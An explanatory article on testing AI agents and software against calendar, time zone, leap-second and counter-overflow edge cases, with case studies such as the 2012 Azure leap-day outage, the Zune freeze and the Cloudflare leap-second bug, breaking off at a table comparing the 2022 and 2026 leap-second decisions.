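# Testing AI agents with calendar, time zone and clock edge cases

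## How computers and AI agents know the time

Calendar, time zone and clock edge cases, called boundary dates here, are dates or times at which a special rule of a calendar, clock or counter changes the right answer. Examples are 29 February, the hour that a city skips when its clocks go forward in spring, and the extra second that timekeepers have occasionally added to a day. Programmers test ordinary software on boundary dates because code that works on most days can fail on these. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks such as booking a meeting or sending a reminder, need the same tests and some new ones. Designing these tests takes some knowledge of how computers represent time and how an agent gets the date.

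### Instants, civil time and offsets

An instant is a point in time that is the same everywhere. Civil time is the date and clock time that people in a place use under its law. If two colleagues join a call at the same instant in January, the one in New York may see 20:00 on Monday while the one in Tokyo sees 10:00 on Tuesday. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the reference for civil times, and an offset is the difference between a local clock and UTC at one instant. New York's offset in January is −05:00, five hours behind UTC, and Tokyo's is +09:00.

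A time zone is more than an offset: it is a region's full set of past and planned offsets. Denver and Phoenix show why the difference matters. In January both cities are at −07:00. In July Denver observes daylight saving time, the part of the year when clocks run an hour ahead, and moves to −06:00, while Phoenix stays where it was. An agent that records a Denver customer's zone as "−07:00" will therefore schedule winter calls correctly and miss summer ones by an hour. Abbreviations are no safer. CST means one thing in China and another in North America, and IST can refer to India, Ireland or Israel, which is why IANA's *Theory and pragmatics of the tz code and data* recommends numeric offsets in their place. (IANA is the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which publishes the time zone data that most software uses.)

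Civil time is set by law, so it cannot be calculated from astronomy or arithmetic alone. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Daylight Saving Time* traces American time zones and clock changes to Title 15 of the US Code, and notes that Congress has moved the dates of the changes by passing new statutes.

Most computers store instants internally as a count from a zero point, or epoch. On Unix and its many descendants, the epoch is 00:00:00 UTC on 1 January 1970 and the count is in seconds. The count is the same in Denver and in Tokyo. Software converts it to civil time only for display, using the local rules. According to *Daylight Saving Time Rules* from NIST, the US standards agency that distributes official time, the agency's time services all broadcast UTC, and each computer's operating system applies the corrections for time zone and daylight saving. A computer can therefore keep UTC to within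 a fraction of a second and still show the wrong hour because its rules are out of date.

### The tz database

Computers get their time zone rules mostly from the tz database, a public file of time zone histories and predictions. It names each zone after a place, as in America/New_York or Europe/Paris, and lists the known clock changes there. The 2024 edition of POSIX, the international standard for Unix-like systems, requires support for it.

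An entry is compact enough to read by hand. The copy in NetBSD's *tzdb data for North and Central America and environs* (NetBSD is a free Unix-like operating system) gives America/New_York a standard offset of −5:00 and attaches it to a set of rules named "US". The spring rule reads:

`Rule US 2007 max - Mar Sun>=8 2:00 1:00 D`

From 2007 onward, clocks move to one hour ahead of standard time at 2:00 local time on the first Sunday on or after 8 March, which is always the second Sunday of the month. Under a matching line, clocks return to standard time at 2:00 on the first Sunday on or after 1 November.

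A rule "with no end year" is a prediction. IANA warns that its database is not authoritative and that future entries become wrong whenever a government changes its rules. IANA's example is a meeting set for 13:00 Dublin time next 1 October. If software converts that time to UTC and keeps only the result, and Ireland then changes its daylight saving rules, the reminder will go off at the wrong hour. It is safer to store a future appointment as its civil time and zone name, and to convert it again when the rules change. For a past event, the instant is enough.

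Such changes are common. IANA (2026) announced release 2026c in July, mainly because the Canadian province of Alberta had decided to stop changing its clocks and stay at −06:00. The release also records Morocco's move to permanent UTC from 20 September. A program using the previous release would give the correct time in New York but the wrong time in Calgary from November. Two correct programs can therefore disagree about the same appointment, so anyone who writes down the expected answer to a time zone question should include the release that produced it.

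### Skipped and repeated hours

The New York rules produce both a skipped hour and a repeated hour. In 2027, 8 March is a Monday, so the spring change comes on Sunday 14 March. The clocks jump from 02:00 to 03:00, and readings in the skipped hour, such as 02:30, correspond to no instant. The autumn change comes on Sunday 7 November. The clocks go back from 02:00 to 01:00 and repeat the hour, so 01:30 corresponds to two instants, 05:30 UTC and 06:30 UTC.

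| UTC | Seconds since the 1970 epoch | New York offset | New York clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2027, 06:59:59 | 1,805,007,599 | −05:00 | 01:59:59 |
| 14 March 2027, 07:00:00 | 1,805,007,600 | −04:00 | 03:00:00 |
| 7 November 2027, 05:30:00 | 1,825,565,400 | −04:00 | 01:30:00 |
| 7 November 2027, 06:00:00 | 1,825,567,200 | −05:00 | 01:00:00 |
| 7 November 2027, 06:30:00 | 1,825,569,000 | −05:00 | 01:30:00 |

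The count of seconds continues without a gap or a repeat on both nights. Only the offset from UTC changes, and local time changes with it. Stating the offset removes the ambiguity in November, when 01:30 occurs first at −04:00 and again at −05:00. It doesn't help in March, because 02:30 doesn't occur that night. If a user asks for a reminder at that time, software has to reject the request, ask what the user meant, or apply a rule its makers chose beforehand.

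Errors also arise on these days well away from the hour that is skipped or repeated. In New York, 14 March 2027 lasts 23 hours and 7 November lasts 25, so "24 hours later" and "the same time tomorrow" can be different times. For example, 24 hours after noon on 13 March is 13:00 on 14 March. A job that starts at 01:50 on 7 November, before the clocks go back, and ends at 01:10, after they go back, takes 20 minutes, but subtracting the start time from the end time gives minus 40 minutes.

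Both dates match the US lines in NetBSD's copy of the database, and IANA's notes for release 2026c list no American change. Congress could still change them. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to make daylight saving time permanent, which would end the repeated hour in November. In late October, ABC News' *Senate skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (2026) reported that the Senate was unlikely to act on the bill before the end of the year. A tester who reuses the examples should first run them against the newest release.

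### Leap years and leap seconds

The Gregorian calendar, the civil calendar in most of the world, adds 29 February to every year divisible by 4, except century years not divisible by 400. So 2028 is a leap year and 2000 was one, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. This rule gives 97 leap years in every 400 and an average year of 365.2425 days, which keeps the calendar close to the seasons. Code that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, which is partly why the mistake is hard to notice.

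Leap seconds correct the mismatch between atomic clocks and the Earth's slightly irregular rotation. When timekeepers insert one, the last minute of a UTC day has 61 seconds, and the clock reads 23:59:60 before midnight. Leap seconds began in 1972, and the bodies responsible plan to end them by 2035.

POSIX requires that the Unix count exclude leap seconds. Every day therefore adds exactly 86,400 to the count, even a day that lasted 86,401 seconds, so subtracting two counts from either side of a leap second gives a result one second too short. There is no agreement on what a computer's clock should do during the extra second. IANA notes that the POSIX clock officially stops, while at least one proposed standard has it jump back by a second. In practice, most systems let the clock creep forward very slowly during the leap second, or run it slightly slow for a while around it. This makes no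 difference for a meeting, but it can cause a program that sorts events by time to put them in the wrong order.

### Wall clocks and monotonic clocks

A computer keeps at least two kinds of clock. The wall clock gives the date and time of day. Its hardware drifts, so the operating system regularly compares it with a time server and corrects it. An administrator can also set it by hand. Either change can move the clock backwards. A monotonic clock only measures elapsed time. It never runs backwards, but it counts from an arbitrary point, often when the machine started, so its reading doesn't give the date.

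A program that has to stop waiting after 30 seconds should use the monotonic clock, because a correction to the wall clock during the wait could lengthen the wait, cut it short or produce a negative duration. A program that has to send a message at 09:00 on Friday needs the wall clock and the time zone rules.

A daylight saving change alters only the conversion to local time, whereas a clock correction alters the underlying count. A tester who simulates one learns little about how a program would handle the other.

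### Where an agent gets the date

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. An LLM agent is such a model connected to tools and run in a loop. At each step, the surrounding program sends the model a block of text called the context, which contains the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The model outputs either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a calendar search. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit.

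No part of this loop keeps time. The model does no work between calls, so a pause of three seconds and a pause of three weeks leave the same text in the context unless another part of the system adds a timestamp. The model can get a date from three places.

One source of evidence about the current date is the model's training data, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model with no other evidence can only infer the current date from this data, and its estimate may be months or years too early.

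The second is text in the context. A developer can write today's date into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation), and dates also appear in emails, file names and the user's messages. Such text is correct for the moment it was written but does not update afterward.

The third source is a tool that the agent can call to read the system clock or do date arithmetic. The answer is only as accurate as that machine's clock and time zone setting, and it helps only if the model calls the tool and uses the result.

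Open WebUI, a web interface for running language models, combines the last two. According to Open WebUI's *Temporal Awareness (Date & Time)*, the software by default inserts three values into the system prompt: CURRENT_DATE as year, month and day, CURRENT_TIME as hours and minutes, and CURRENT_WEEKDAY. Developers can also put these names in double curly brackets in their own prompts, and the software fills in the current values. During the repeated hour in New York, with the software set to local time, the model would receive 2027-11-07, 01:30 and Sunday.

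It would receive the same three values an hour later, and none of them contains an offset or a time zone. The guide also says that models are aware of the time zone, so testers may want to check the text that actually reaches the model before blaming the model for an error.

Open WebUI gives models that can call tools two functions for working with time. get_current_timestamp returns the current Unix timestamp and a date string, and calculate_timestamp works out relative dates such as "3 days ago". In the guide's example, a user asks for the notes written "last Tuesday". A model without tools might guess the date wrongly, while a model with them first computes the date and then uses it to filter the notes. The model can still pick the wrong date, because on a Thursday some people use "last Tuesday" to mean two days ago and others nine, and a date function can't determine which the user meant.

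The sources may also disagree. During one task, an agent can receive a system prompt written on Monday, a clock tool reading from Tuesday and an email from the week before. If the agent then gives a wrong date, testers cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model started with the wrong date or miscalculated from the right one. They need a record of what the model received and which tools it called.

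### Why time suits testing

Time calculations are easier to grade than much of what people ask of agents. Competent readers may disagree about whether a summary is good, but not about the number of hours between two instants, which a few lines of trusted code can calculate using a known release of the tz database. A tester can score the agent against this reference answer, meaning the correct result under stated rules. The tester must supply the rules because trusted code cannot decide what should happen at 02:30 on 14 March. Once the tester has written them down, a program can generate and grade thousands of cases without a human judge.

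Most difficult dates and clock changes can be predicted, unlike the unusual requests that might confuse an agent. The next 29 February is in 2028, for example, and testers can look up when New York is due to change its clocks. The exceptions are changes in the law, which sometimes come with only a few months' notice.

Finally, ordinary use is a poor way to find these faults. A date that is wrong by a day or a meeting that is wrong by an hour is still valid, so the program does not crash or show an error message. *The pitfalls of datetime*, a guide from whenever, a Python date and time library, describes how Python's standard date module leads even experienced developers to make mistakes, often subtle ones that appear only in production and involve daylight saving time, time zones or arithmetic. An agent can make such a mistake harder to notice by fluently confirming the booking with the wrong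 time, and the user may find out only when nobody else joins the call.

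## Failures at leap days and counter limits

The best-documented date failures are outages, because people usually investigate an outage but often don't investigate a wrong date that leaves the system running. These cases therefore show how date code breaks better than they show how often it breaks. For several of them, a company, regulator or auditor has published enough detail to trace the fault to one line of code or one number.

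### Leap days

On 29 February 2012, a miscalculated date disrupted Windows Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, for more than a day. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012*, customers' applications ran on virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. Each virtual machine contained a program called the guest agent (ordinary software, not an AI agent), which had to create an encryption certificate valid for one year before it could connect to the server. The guest agent calculated the expiry date by adding one to the current year, which that day produced 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist. It therefore failed to create the certificate and shut down.

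At first this affected only virtual machines that were starting up, but Azure's automatic repairs spread the damage. The server waited 25 minutes for a connection and restarted the virtual machine, which failed again. After three failures the server's management software reported a hardware fault, because its designers had assumed that a guest agent with a software problem would send an error message. Azure then took the server out of use and recreated its virtual machines on healthy servers, where the new guest agents made the same calculation and failed too. The cascade stopped only when the number of failed servers in a cluster of about 1,000 reached a safety limit, which halted automatic repairs there.

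The failures began at midnight UTC, which was 16:00 on 28 February at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. The first clusters reached the safety limit 75 minutes later, after three waits of 25 minutes. Engineers found the cause at 18:38 Seattle time and at 18:55 stopped customers everywhere from deploying or changing applications, which Microsoft had never done before. They then sent seven clusters a repair with an incompatible networking component, which disconnected every virtual machine there, including the healthy ones. They had tested the repair on one server without checking that its virtual machines could reach the network. Microsoft declared all services healthy at 02:15 on 1 March, just over 34 hours after the first failure.

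Adding a year to 29 February has no single right answer, because a contract might put the anniversary on 28 February or 1 March. A test of yearly renewals therefore needs a stated rule, as does a test of reminders set for a skipped hour.

In Microsoft's portable music player, the Zune, the fault was a wrong count of days on a perfectly valid date. On 31 December 2008 the 30 GB model froze. Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, reproduces the loop that converted a count of days into a year and a day of that year. Rewritten in Python, it is:

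```python
year = 1980
while days > 365:
    if is_leap(year):
        if days > 366:
            days = days - 366
            year = year + 1
    else:
        days = days - 365
        year = year + 1
```

The variable `days` starts as a count of days in which 1 January 1980 is day 1. Each pass through the loop subtracts a year's days, until `days` is the day of the current year. On 31 December 2008 the count starts at 10,593. The years 1980 to 2007 use up 10,227 days, which leaves `days` at 366 and `year` at 2008. The loop runs again because 366 is more than 365, but in a leap year it changes the variables only if `days` is more than 366. Neither variable changes, so the loop repeats forever.

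Princeton CITP gives the starting count as 10,592, which is one day too low. The post counts 1 January 1980 as day 1, but 10,592 is the number of days after that date. Starting from 10,592, the loop would have ended normally at day 365, which is 30 December.

The players recovered without a repair. Microsoft blamed the driver for the internal clock in *30GB Zune issues noted today, related to time and the leap year* (2008) and told owners that the problem would clear on 1 January. By then the remaining count was 367, so the loop could subtract 366 and finish at day 1 of 2009. The code fails on only one of the 1,461 days in an ordinary four-year cycle, the last day of the leap year, so a tester who tried only 29 February would have missed the bug. The first Zunes went on sale in 2006, so no owner had used one on the last day of a leap year before 2008.

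Readers who commented on the Princeton post traced the code to the chip maker Freescale and reported that the same source file contained a nearly identical routine without the fault. *A glitch in February of the year 0* (Gelbmann, 2026) describes a similar pair of routines in timelib, the date library used by the programming language PHP. Both convert a Unix count into a calendar date, but one is wrong by a day throughout February of the year 0. All recent PHP releases still had the error in June 2026. Few programs need dates that old, but a colleague of Gelbmann's noticed the error while testing timestamps from the distant past. PHP offers three supposedly equivalent ways to make the conversion, and only one gives the wrong day, so a test that compared their results for that month would also have exposed the error.

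Software that handles one leap day correctly may still fail on the next. On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped accepting payment. Reuters' *'Leap year glitch' shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps* (2024) lists Allied Fuel, Gull, Z Energy and BP among the affected brands, all of which used payment software from Invenco. John Scott of Invenco told RNZ, in *Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'* (2024), that the system was down for about 14 hours. The Waikato Herald reported an outage of more than 10 hours. Invenco supplied about 1,200 sites, although not all of them necessarily failed.

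Scott said the system had run without this problem for 15 years, which included three earlier leap days, until a recent software upgrade introduced it. The case shows that an upgrade can introduce a leap-day fault, but Scott did not explain what the faulty code did.

Other software failed on the same day. *NZ Leap Day Self Pay Petrol Pump Failures* (Masters, 2024), a thread on the tz database's mailing list, quotes a message from Paul Eggert, the database's maintainer, reporting that four Japanese prefectures had been unable to issue driving licences and that two video games had broken. The licence failure came at about 20:15 local time, far from midnight in either Japan or UTC, and Eggert wondered whether a daily job had triggered it. Another contributor, Doug Ewell, saw the failures as an answer to people who blame the trouble with leap seconds on their unpredictability, since the dates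 of leap days have been known for centuries and programmers still get them wrong.

### Unix time and 2038

A computer usually stores a whole number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. When a count goes past the largest number that fits, it overflows. Depending on the software, the count may return to zero or become a large negative number, or the program may stop.

Many older systems store Unix time, the number of seconds since the epoch of 00:00:00 UTC on 1 January 1970, in a signed 32-bit number. One bit effectively holds the sign, so the maximum is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. That many seconds is 24,855 days, 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds, so the last time the counter can represent is 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, as the encyclopaedia article *Year 2038 problem* explains, the value becomes −2³¹, which software reads as 2³¹ seconds before the epoch, or 20:45:52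 UTC on 13 December 1901.

Programs that handle future dates can reach the limit much sooner. A 15-year loan signed in December 2026 ends in December 2041, so a 32-bit program can already fail when it calculates the final payment date.

The remedy is to store the count in 64 bits, which is enough for about 292 billion years. The epoch stays the same, and new devices still count from 1970 (Stegner, 2026, *Your new tech is still stuck in the year 1970*). The hard part is changing every program that shares the number, because a program that expects a 32-bit time will misread a 64-bit one. Linux has supported 64-bit time on 32-bit hardware since 2020. LWN, a Linux news site, reported from an earlier debate among developers of the Debian operating system that work on the kernel (the core of the system) was the nearest to completion. Debian still had to convert the thousands of programs built on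 top of it.

That conversion is now largely complete. Giraud (2024) announced that February that it had begun in Debian's development version, and Debian 13, released in August 2025, includes the change. TechSpot described it as covering both 32-bit and 64-bit versions, but GIXtools' *Debian shifts to 64-bit time storage to head off Epochalypse* noted an exception for the oldest supported hardware.

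PHP's developers were still arguing about the year 2038 problem in mid-2025. In *Year 2038 issue* (2025), Marc Bennewitz warned that timestamps in 32-bit PHP had only 12 and a half years left. One reply was that PHP had dealt with the problem long ago and that people on 32-bit versions should move to 64-bit machines. Another suggestion was to discourage 32-bit versions now and drop them in a release six or seven years away.

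In 2026, the operating system of an up-to-date 64-bit server is unlikely to overflow its count of seconds. The server can still run an old program, read an old file format or write to a database column that holds only 32 bits. Computers embedded in machines such as cars and industrial equipment are also a concern because owners keep them for so long. Corbet's *2038* (2017) warned that some systems installed in 2017 would still be in service at the 2038 deadline. Owners may not know how these devices store the time, so the number at risk is hard to estimate.

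### Shorter counters and dates written as numbers

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number and a count of seconds within the week. In the original civil signal the week number has 10 bits, so it counts from 0 to 1,023 and then resets to 0. A full cycle lasts 7,168 days, or about 19.6 years. The count began at the start of 6 January 1980 and reset in August 1999 and April 2019. *GPS Week Number Rollover*, a US government page, gives the time of the second reset as 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April 2019. This was 18 seconds before midnight because GPS time does not include leap seconds and was by then 18 seconds ahead of UTC.

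The GPS satellites were working as designed. A receiver has to determine which 1,024-week cycle the current date falls in, and U.S. Navy guidance makes its manufacturers and users responsible for this. Many receivers have software that treats a fixed date as the earliest possible one. Such a receiver fails 1,024 weeks after that date, which helps explain why some equipment went wrong months before or after April 2019. A bug in GPSD, a program that passes GPS time to computers, could have set system clocks back 1,024 weeks, from the week beginning 24 October 2021 to the week beginning 10 March 2002.

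The 2019 reset brought down New York City's wireless network, which about 10 city agencies used, including those responsible for public safety. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019) found that the network's GPS receivers were running outdated software. The Department of Homeland Security had warned operators a year earlier. An update was available for purchase, but someone had to visit every site to install it, and the contractor had not raised the option with the city. After the reset, the radio sites lost their GPS connection and ran on stored time data. As that data expired, the sites lost synchronization with one another and failed one by one through the night, so a test that ended a few minutes after the reset would have found the network still running. The city did not fully restore the network until 17 April.

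For receivers that rely on the original GPS signal, the week number next resets on 20 November 2038, ten months after the Unix time limit. Newer GPS signals use a 13-bit week number, which won't reset until 2137.

Some counters overflow after a fixed running time, whatever the date. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an urgent order about the Boeing 787 (Federal Register, 2015). Each of the aircraft's generator control units contained a software counter that would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had been switched on at the same time, they would all shut down at once, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. Boeing had discovered the problem in laboratory testing.

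The FAA did not give the size of the counter, but the arithmetic suggests a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 2³¹ counts, or 248.55 days. Until Boeing had a permanent repair, the order required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which the FAA estimated would cost $85 per aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that routine with new software. The later order covered 55 aircraft registered in the United States, according to FlightGlobal's *Software update to address 787 AC power glitch*.

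A counter can also overflow because of how a programmer writes a date. On 1 January 2022, on-premises Microsoft Exchange servers stopped delivering email. Exchange scanned messages for malware, and each scanner update had a ten-digit version number. As Packet Storm's *Microsoft Fixes Y2K22 Exchange Bug That Crashed Servers Worldwide* explains, the first two digits stood for the year. The update for New Year's Day was 2201010001, which can be read as 22-01-01 followed by a serial number.

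*Y2k22 bug in Microsoft Exchange causes failure in email delivery* (Paganini, 2022) reports researcher Joseph Roosen's finding that Exchange stored the version number as a signed 32-bit integer. Version numbers beginning with 21 and a valid month fit within the limit of 2,147,483,647, but those beginning with 22 exceed it. Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022) confirmed that a check of the version number had crashed the scanner and left messages waiting in queues. Unix time was nowhere near its limit that day, so a tester who looked only for 2038 problems would have missed the fault.

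### The year 2000

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was an overflow in decimal digits. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save scarce memory, so 99 rolled over to 00 and a program could mistake 2000 for 1900. A person born in 1960 would then appear to be minus 60 years old. Governments and companies spent years looking for such code, and the failures on 1 January 2000 were mostly minor.

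People still disagree about why Y2K caused few serious failures. Posch (2026), in *The Y2K Bug In BSD 2.11 That Survived 2000*, credits the work of countless engineers, and i24NEWS's *Y2K bug* (2026) likewise stresses the long preparation. Sceptics reply that some countries did far less repair work and also had few serious failures. Accettura, a blogger who rejects the charge that the danger was overblown, cites estimates of $300 billion to $600 billion for the cost, but a high cost does not show that all of the work was necessary. The comparison between countries is also inconclusive, because some of those that did less repair work depended less on computers and others used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. The most likely explanation is that repairs prevented real failures and that many of the remaining errors would have been harmless.

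Some of those errors are still turning up. Posch describes one that a developer had just found in BSD 2.11, an old version of Unix. *19126 год, PDP-11 и призрак Y2K* (Antipov, 2026) is a Russian report on the same bug. The year in its title, 19126, is what a program displays in 2026 if it prints "19" followed by the number of years since 1900, which is 126.

### Rounding error in the Patriot system

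On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, attributes the failure to a small error that grew for as long as the system stayed on. The clock had not overflowed, although people often list the failure alongside overflows.

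The Patriot counted time since start-up in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, its computer converted this count into seconds using 24-bit registers (small stores for numbers in a calculation). One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the 24-bit version was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error had reached about 0.34 seconds (GAO gives 0.3433).

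The radar used the predicted position to decide which part of the sky to search. GAO calculates that after 100 hours the search area was off by 687 metres, which implies a target speed of 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed given elsewhere in the GAO report, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres. Both distances are far greater than the 137 metres at which, according to GAO, the radar lost its target after about 20 hours.

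Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data showing that the search area shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. Officials corrected the software but assumed that nobody ran the system for that long, and they did not calculate how long it could run before becoming useless. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without defining the phrase. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the error to zero. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software reached it the next day.

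### The cases by mechanism

| Mechanism | Cases | When the fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid date built | Azure, 2012 | When code adds one to the year on 29 February |
| Wrong day count | Zune, 2008; PHP's timelib | On day 366 of a leap year; in February of the year 0 |
| Overflow of a stored date | Two-digit years; Exchange, 2022; GPS weeks; 32-bit Unix time | When the software handles a date past the limit, which may still be in the future |
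| Overflow of a running-time counter | Boeing 787 | After 248 days of continuous power |
| Accumulated error | Patriot, 1991 | Gradually, from start-up |

The New Zealand pumps do not fit into any row, because Invenco did not publish the faulty calculation. For the other failures, the mechanism determines what a tester has to control. Setting a computer's date to 29 February 2028 is enough to expose a mistake like Azure's, and 31 December 2028 would expose one like the Zune's. Changing the date would not have revealed the faults in the 787 or the Patriot, because their counters started when the power came on. A tester has to leave such a system running long enough to find the fault, or start its counter near the value at which it fails.

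## Failures when clocks are adjusted or time zone rules change

In the Azure and Zune failures, the computer's clock was right but the code mishandled the date. Other failures begin when timekeepers adjust the clock or when a government changes the rules for converting UTC to local time. Leap seconds caused the best-known clock failures, even though timekeepers announced each one months ahead.

### The Linux fault of 30 June 2012

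When timekeepers added a leap second at the end of 30 June 2012, many Linux servers began running at full load while doing little useful work. The discussion site Reddit was down for 40 minutes, according to Popular Science's *The leap second's time will be up in 2035*. The leap second also disrupted the airline Qantas's booking system and stranded passengers, according to 许 (2026) in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*. LinkedIn had problems too, according to Dickinson (2026) in *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*.

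The fault was in the Linux kernel, which inserts a leap second by setting its wall clock back one second, so the last second of the day occurs twice. The kernel's timers, which wake waiting programs at chosen times, kept a separate record of the difference between the wall clock and the monotonic clock. In 2012, the code that set the wall clock back did not update this record, so the timers then ran one second ahead of the clock that programs read.

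A program might read the time as 00:00:10.00 and set a kernel timer for 00:00:10.05. The kernel's timers were one second ahead, at 00:00:11.00, so the timer expired at once. The program then read the clock again, which had not yet reached 00:00:10.05, and set another timer. This loop could repeat thousands of times a second. Java programs and databases often wait for fractions of a second, and they used all the processor time they could get. A program that set a timer for a minute woke one second early, and its owner probably noticed nothing.

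Administrators could stop the problem by setting the clock, even to the time it already showed, because setting it did update the timers' record. A tester who simulated the leap second by setting the clock back by hand would therefore have missed the fault. To reproduce it, a tester had to tell the kernel that a leap second was due and let the kernel's own code insert it.

### Cloudflare's negative duration

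The leap second at the end of 31 December 2016 caused a smaller failure at Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic and DNS queries for other sites. A DNS query looks up the numerical address for a website's name. Graham-Cumming traces the fault through the company's DNS program, RRDNS, in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*.

Some Cloudflare customers had pointed their site to another domain name instead of an IP address, so RRDNS had to look that name up. It could send the lookup to any of several internal servers, and it favoured those that had been answering fastest. It timed each lookup by subtracting the wall-clock reading before it from the reading after it. The programmers had assumed that the result could never be negative.

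The table shows how it could be, on a clock that repeats a second.

| UTC | Unix time on a clock that steps back |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:59.998 | 1,483,228,799.998 |
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:60.003 | 1,483,228,799.003 |
| 1 January 2017, 00:00:00.000 | 1,483,228,800.000 |

A lookup that started at the time in the top row and ended at the time in the middle row took 5 milliseconds, but subtracting the Unix times gives -995 milliseconds.

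RRDNS smoothed its measurements, so it took several bad values to push the smoothed time for a server below zero. RRDNS passed these times to rand.Int63n, a function in the Go programming language that picks a random whole number below a given limit. Because the limit was negative, the function raised an error called a panic. RRDNS caught the panic and kept running, but it could not complete the lookup, and the visitor's query failed.

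At the peak, about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare failed, and fewer than 1% of web requests encountered an error. Engineers confirmed the problem at 00:34 UTC and had a fix running in the worst-hit data centre by 01:23. The fix changed a single character to stop the software from using negative values when choosing a server. Some failures continued until 06:45, nearly seven hours after the extra second, presumably because the bad values stayed in memory on machines that engineers had not yet repaired and restarted.

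Cloudflare was not the only company with a bug that night. Strowes's *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second* mentions a report from Cisco about its network equipment and notes that leap seconds can trigger code that few people have tested. Timekeepers had inserted only 27 leap seconds in 44 years, at irregular intervals, so the code rarely ran outside a laboratory.

### Monotonic clocks and smearing

A monotonic clock would have prevented Cloudflare's fault, because it does not repeat the second and would have measured the elapsed time as 5 milliseconds. Go offered programmers no such clock at the time. Go 1.9, released in August 2017, added a monotonic reading to the ordinary function for getting the time, so the same subtraction now gives the right answer without code changes.

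This works only within one computer, so a program that compares a time recorded in Dublin with one recorded in Singapore still needs the wall clock. APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* attributes a deeper problem with the Unix wall clock to Unix time serving two goals that can conflict. Unix time gives every day the same length, so it cannot also measure the true elapsed time across a leap second.

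Smearing avoids the repeated second by spreading the leap second over many hours. In a common version, a company's time servers run slightly slow from noon UTC before the leap second until noon UTC after it. Each second lasts about 11.6 microseconds too long, which adds up to one second over the whole period. An ordinary computer's clock can drift by that much when nothing corrects it, and most software tolerates it. The count never goes backwards, and no program has to handle a reading of 23:59:60.

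The smeared clocks are deliberately wrong for a day. When the leap second starts, halfway through the smear, they are half a second behind UTC. When it ends, they are half a second ahead, because UTC has counted the extra second and they have absorbed only half of it. If investigators merge the logs of two companies and only one of them smears, an action could appear to come before the request that caused it.

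Companies have also smeared leap seconds over different periods. The General Conference on Weights and Measures, or CGPM (2022), the meeting of governments that decides how UTC works, complained that operators' methods for handling them followed no agreed standard and threatened the synchronization of critical systems. Some of the companies that had developed these methods wanted to abolish leap seconds. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft campaigned for this with NIST in 2022, according to The Independent's *Leap second to be finally scrapped after decades of disruption*.

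### The negative leap second

Every leap second so far has added a second to the day. If the Earth's rotation got ahead of atomic clocks, timekeepers would have to remove a second, and the clock would go from 23:59:58 straight to 00:00:00. The Earth has been turning faster in recent years, making this a practical concern for the first time. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which produces UTC, describes research suggesting that melting polar ice might delay the need to remove a second in *Recent insights into the Earth rotation rate unveil possible consequences* (2024).

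The leap second rules have always allowed timekeepers to remove a second, but no computer has ever handled such a negative leap second outside a test. The CGPM's 2022 resolution says that the insertion of one "has never been foreseen or tested", though "never foreseen" is too strong. BIPM (2025) reported concerns that some synchronization systems might apply the change wrongly, ignore it or crash. A server that ignored it would be one second behind UTC until something corrected its clock.

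Experience with added seconds is a poor guide to what would happen if a second were removed. If Cloudflare's 5-millisecond lookup had spanned a removed second, RRDNS would have recorded 1,005 milliseconds. Because that number is positive, it would not have caused a panic, only made a fast server look slow. A job set to start when the clock reads exactly 23:59:59 would still run if a second were added, perhaps twice. If that second were removed, the job would not run at all, like a reminder set for a skipped hour.

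Patrizia Tavella, who directs the BIPM's Time Department, told Scientific American that keeping leap seconds until 2035 would carry a 30 percent risk of a negative leap second. Nobody knows what damage one would have done. The argument for acting early was that the risk was avoidable and testing every system beforehand was unrealistic.

### The vote to end leap seconds

Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026) reports that the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM) adopted a resolution on 15 October 2026 to make UTC continuous from 20 May 2027. Timekeepers will stop inserting leap seconds and let UTC drift away from UT1, the time scale that follows the Earth's rotation. Dickinson describes the leap second of 31 December 2016 as the last.

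The decision goes well beyond the one of 2022, which many documents still give as the current plan.

| | 2022 decision | 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| When the change takes effect | In or before 2035 | 20 May 2027 |
| Largest difference between UTC and UT1 | Left open, but large enough to keep UTC continuous for at least a century | 3,600 seconds, in place of 0.9 |

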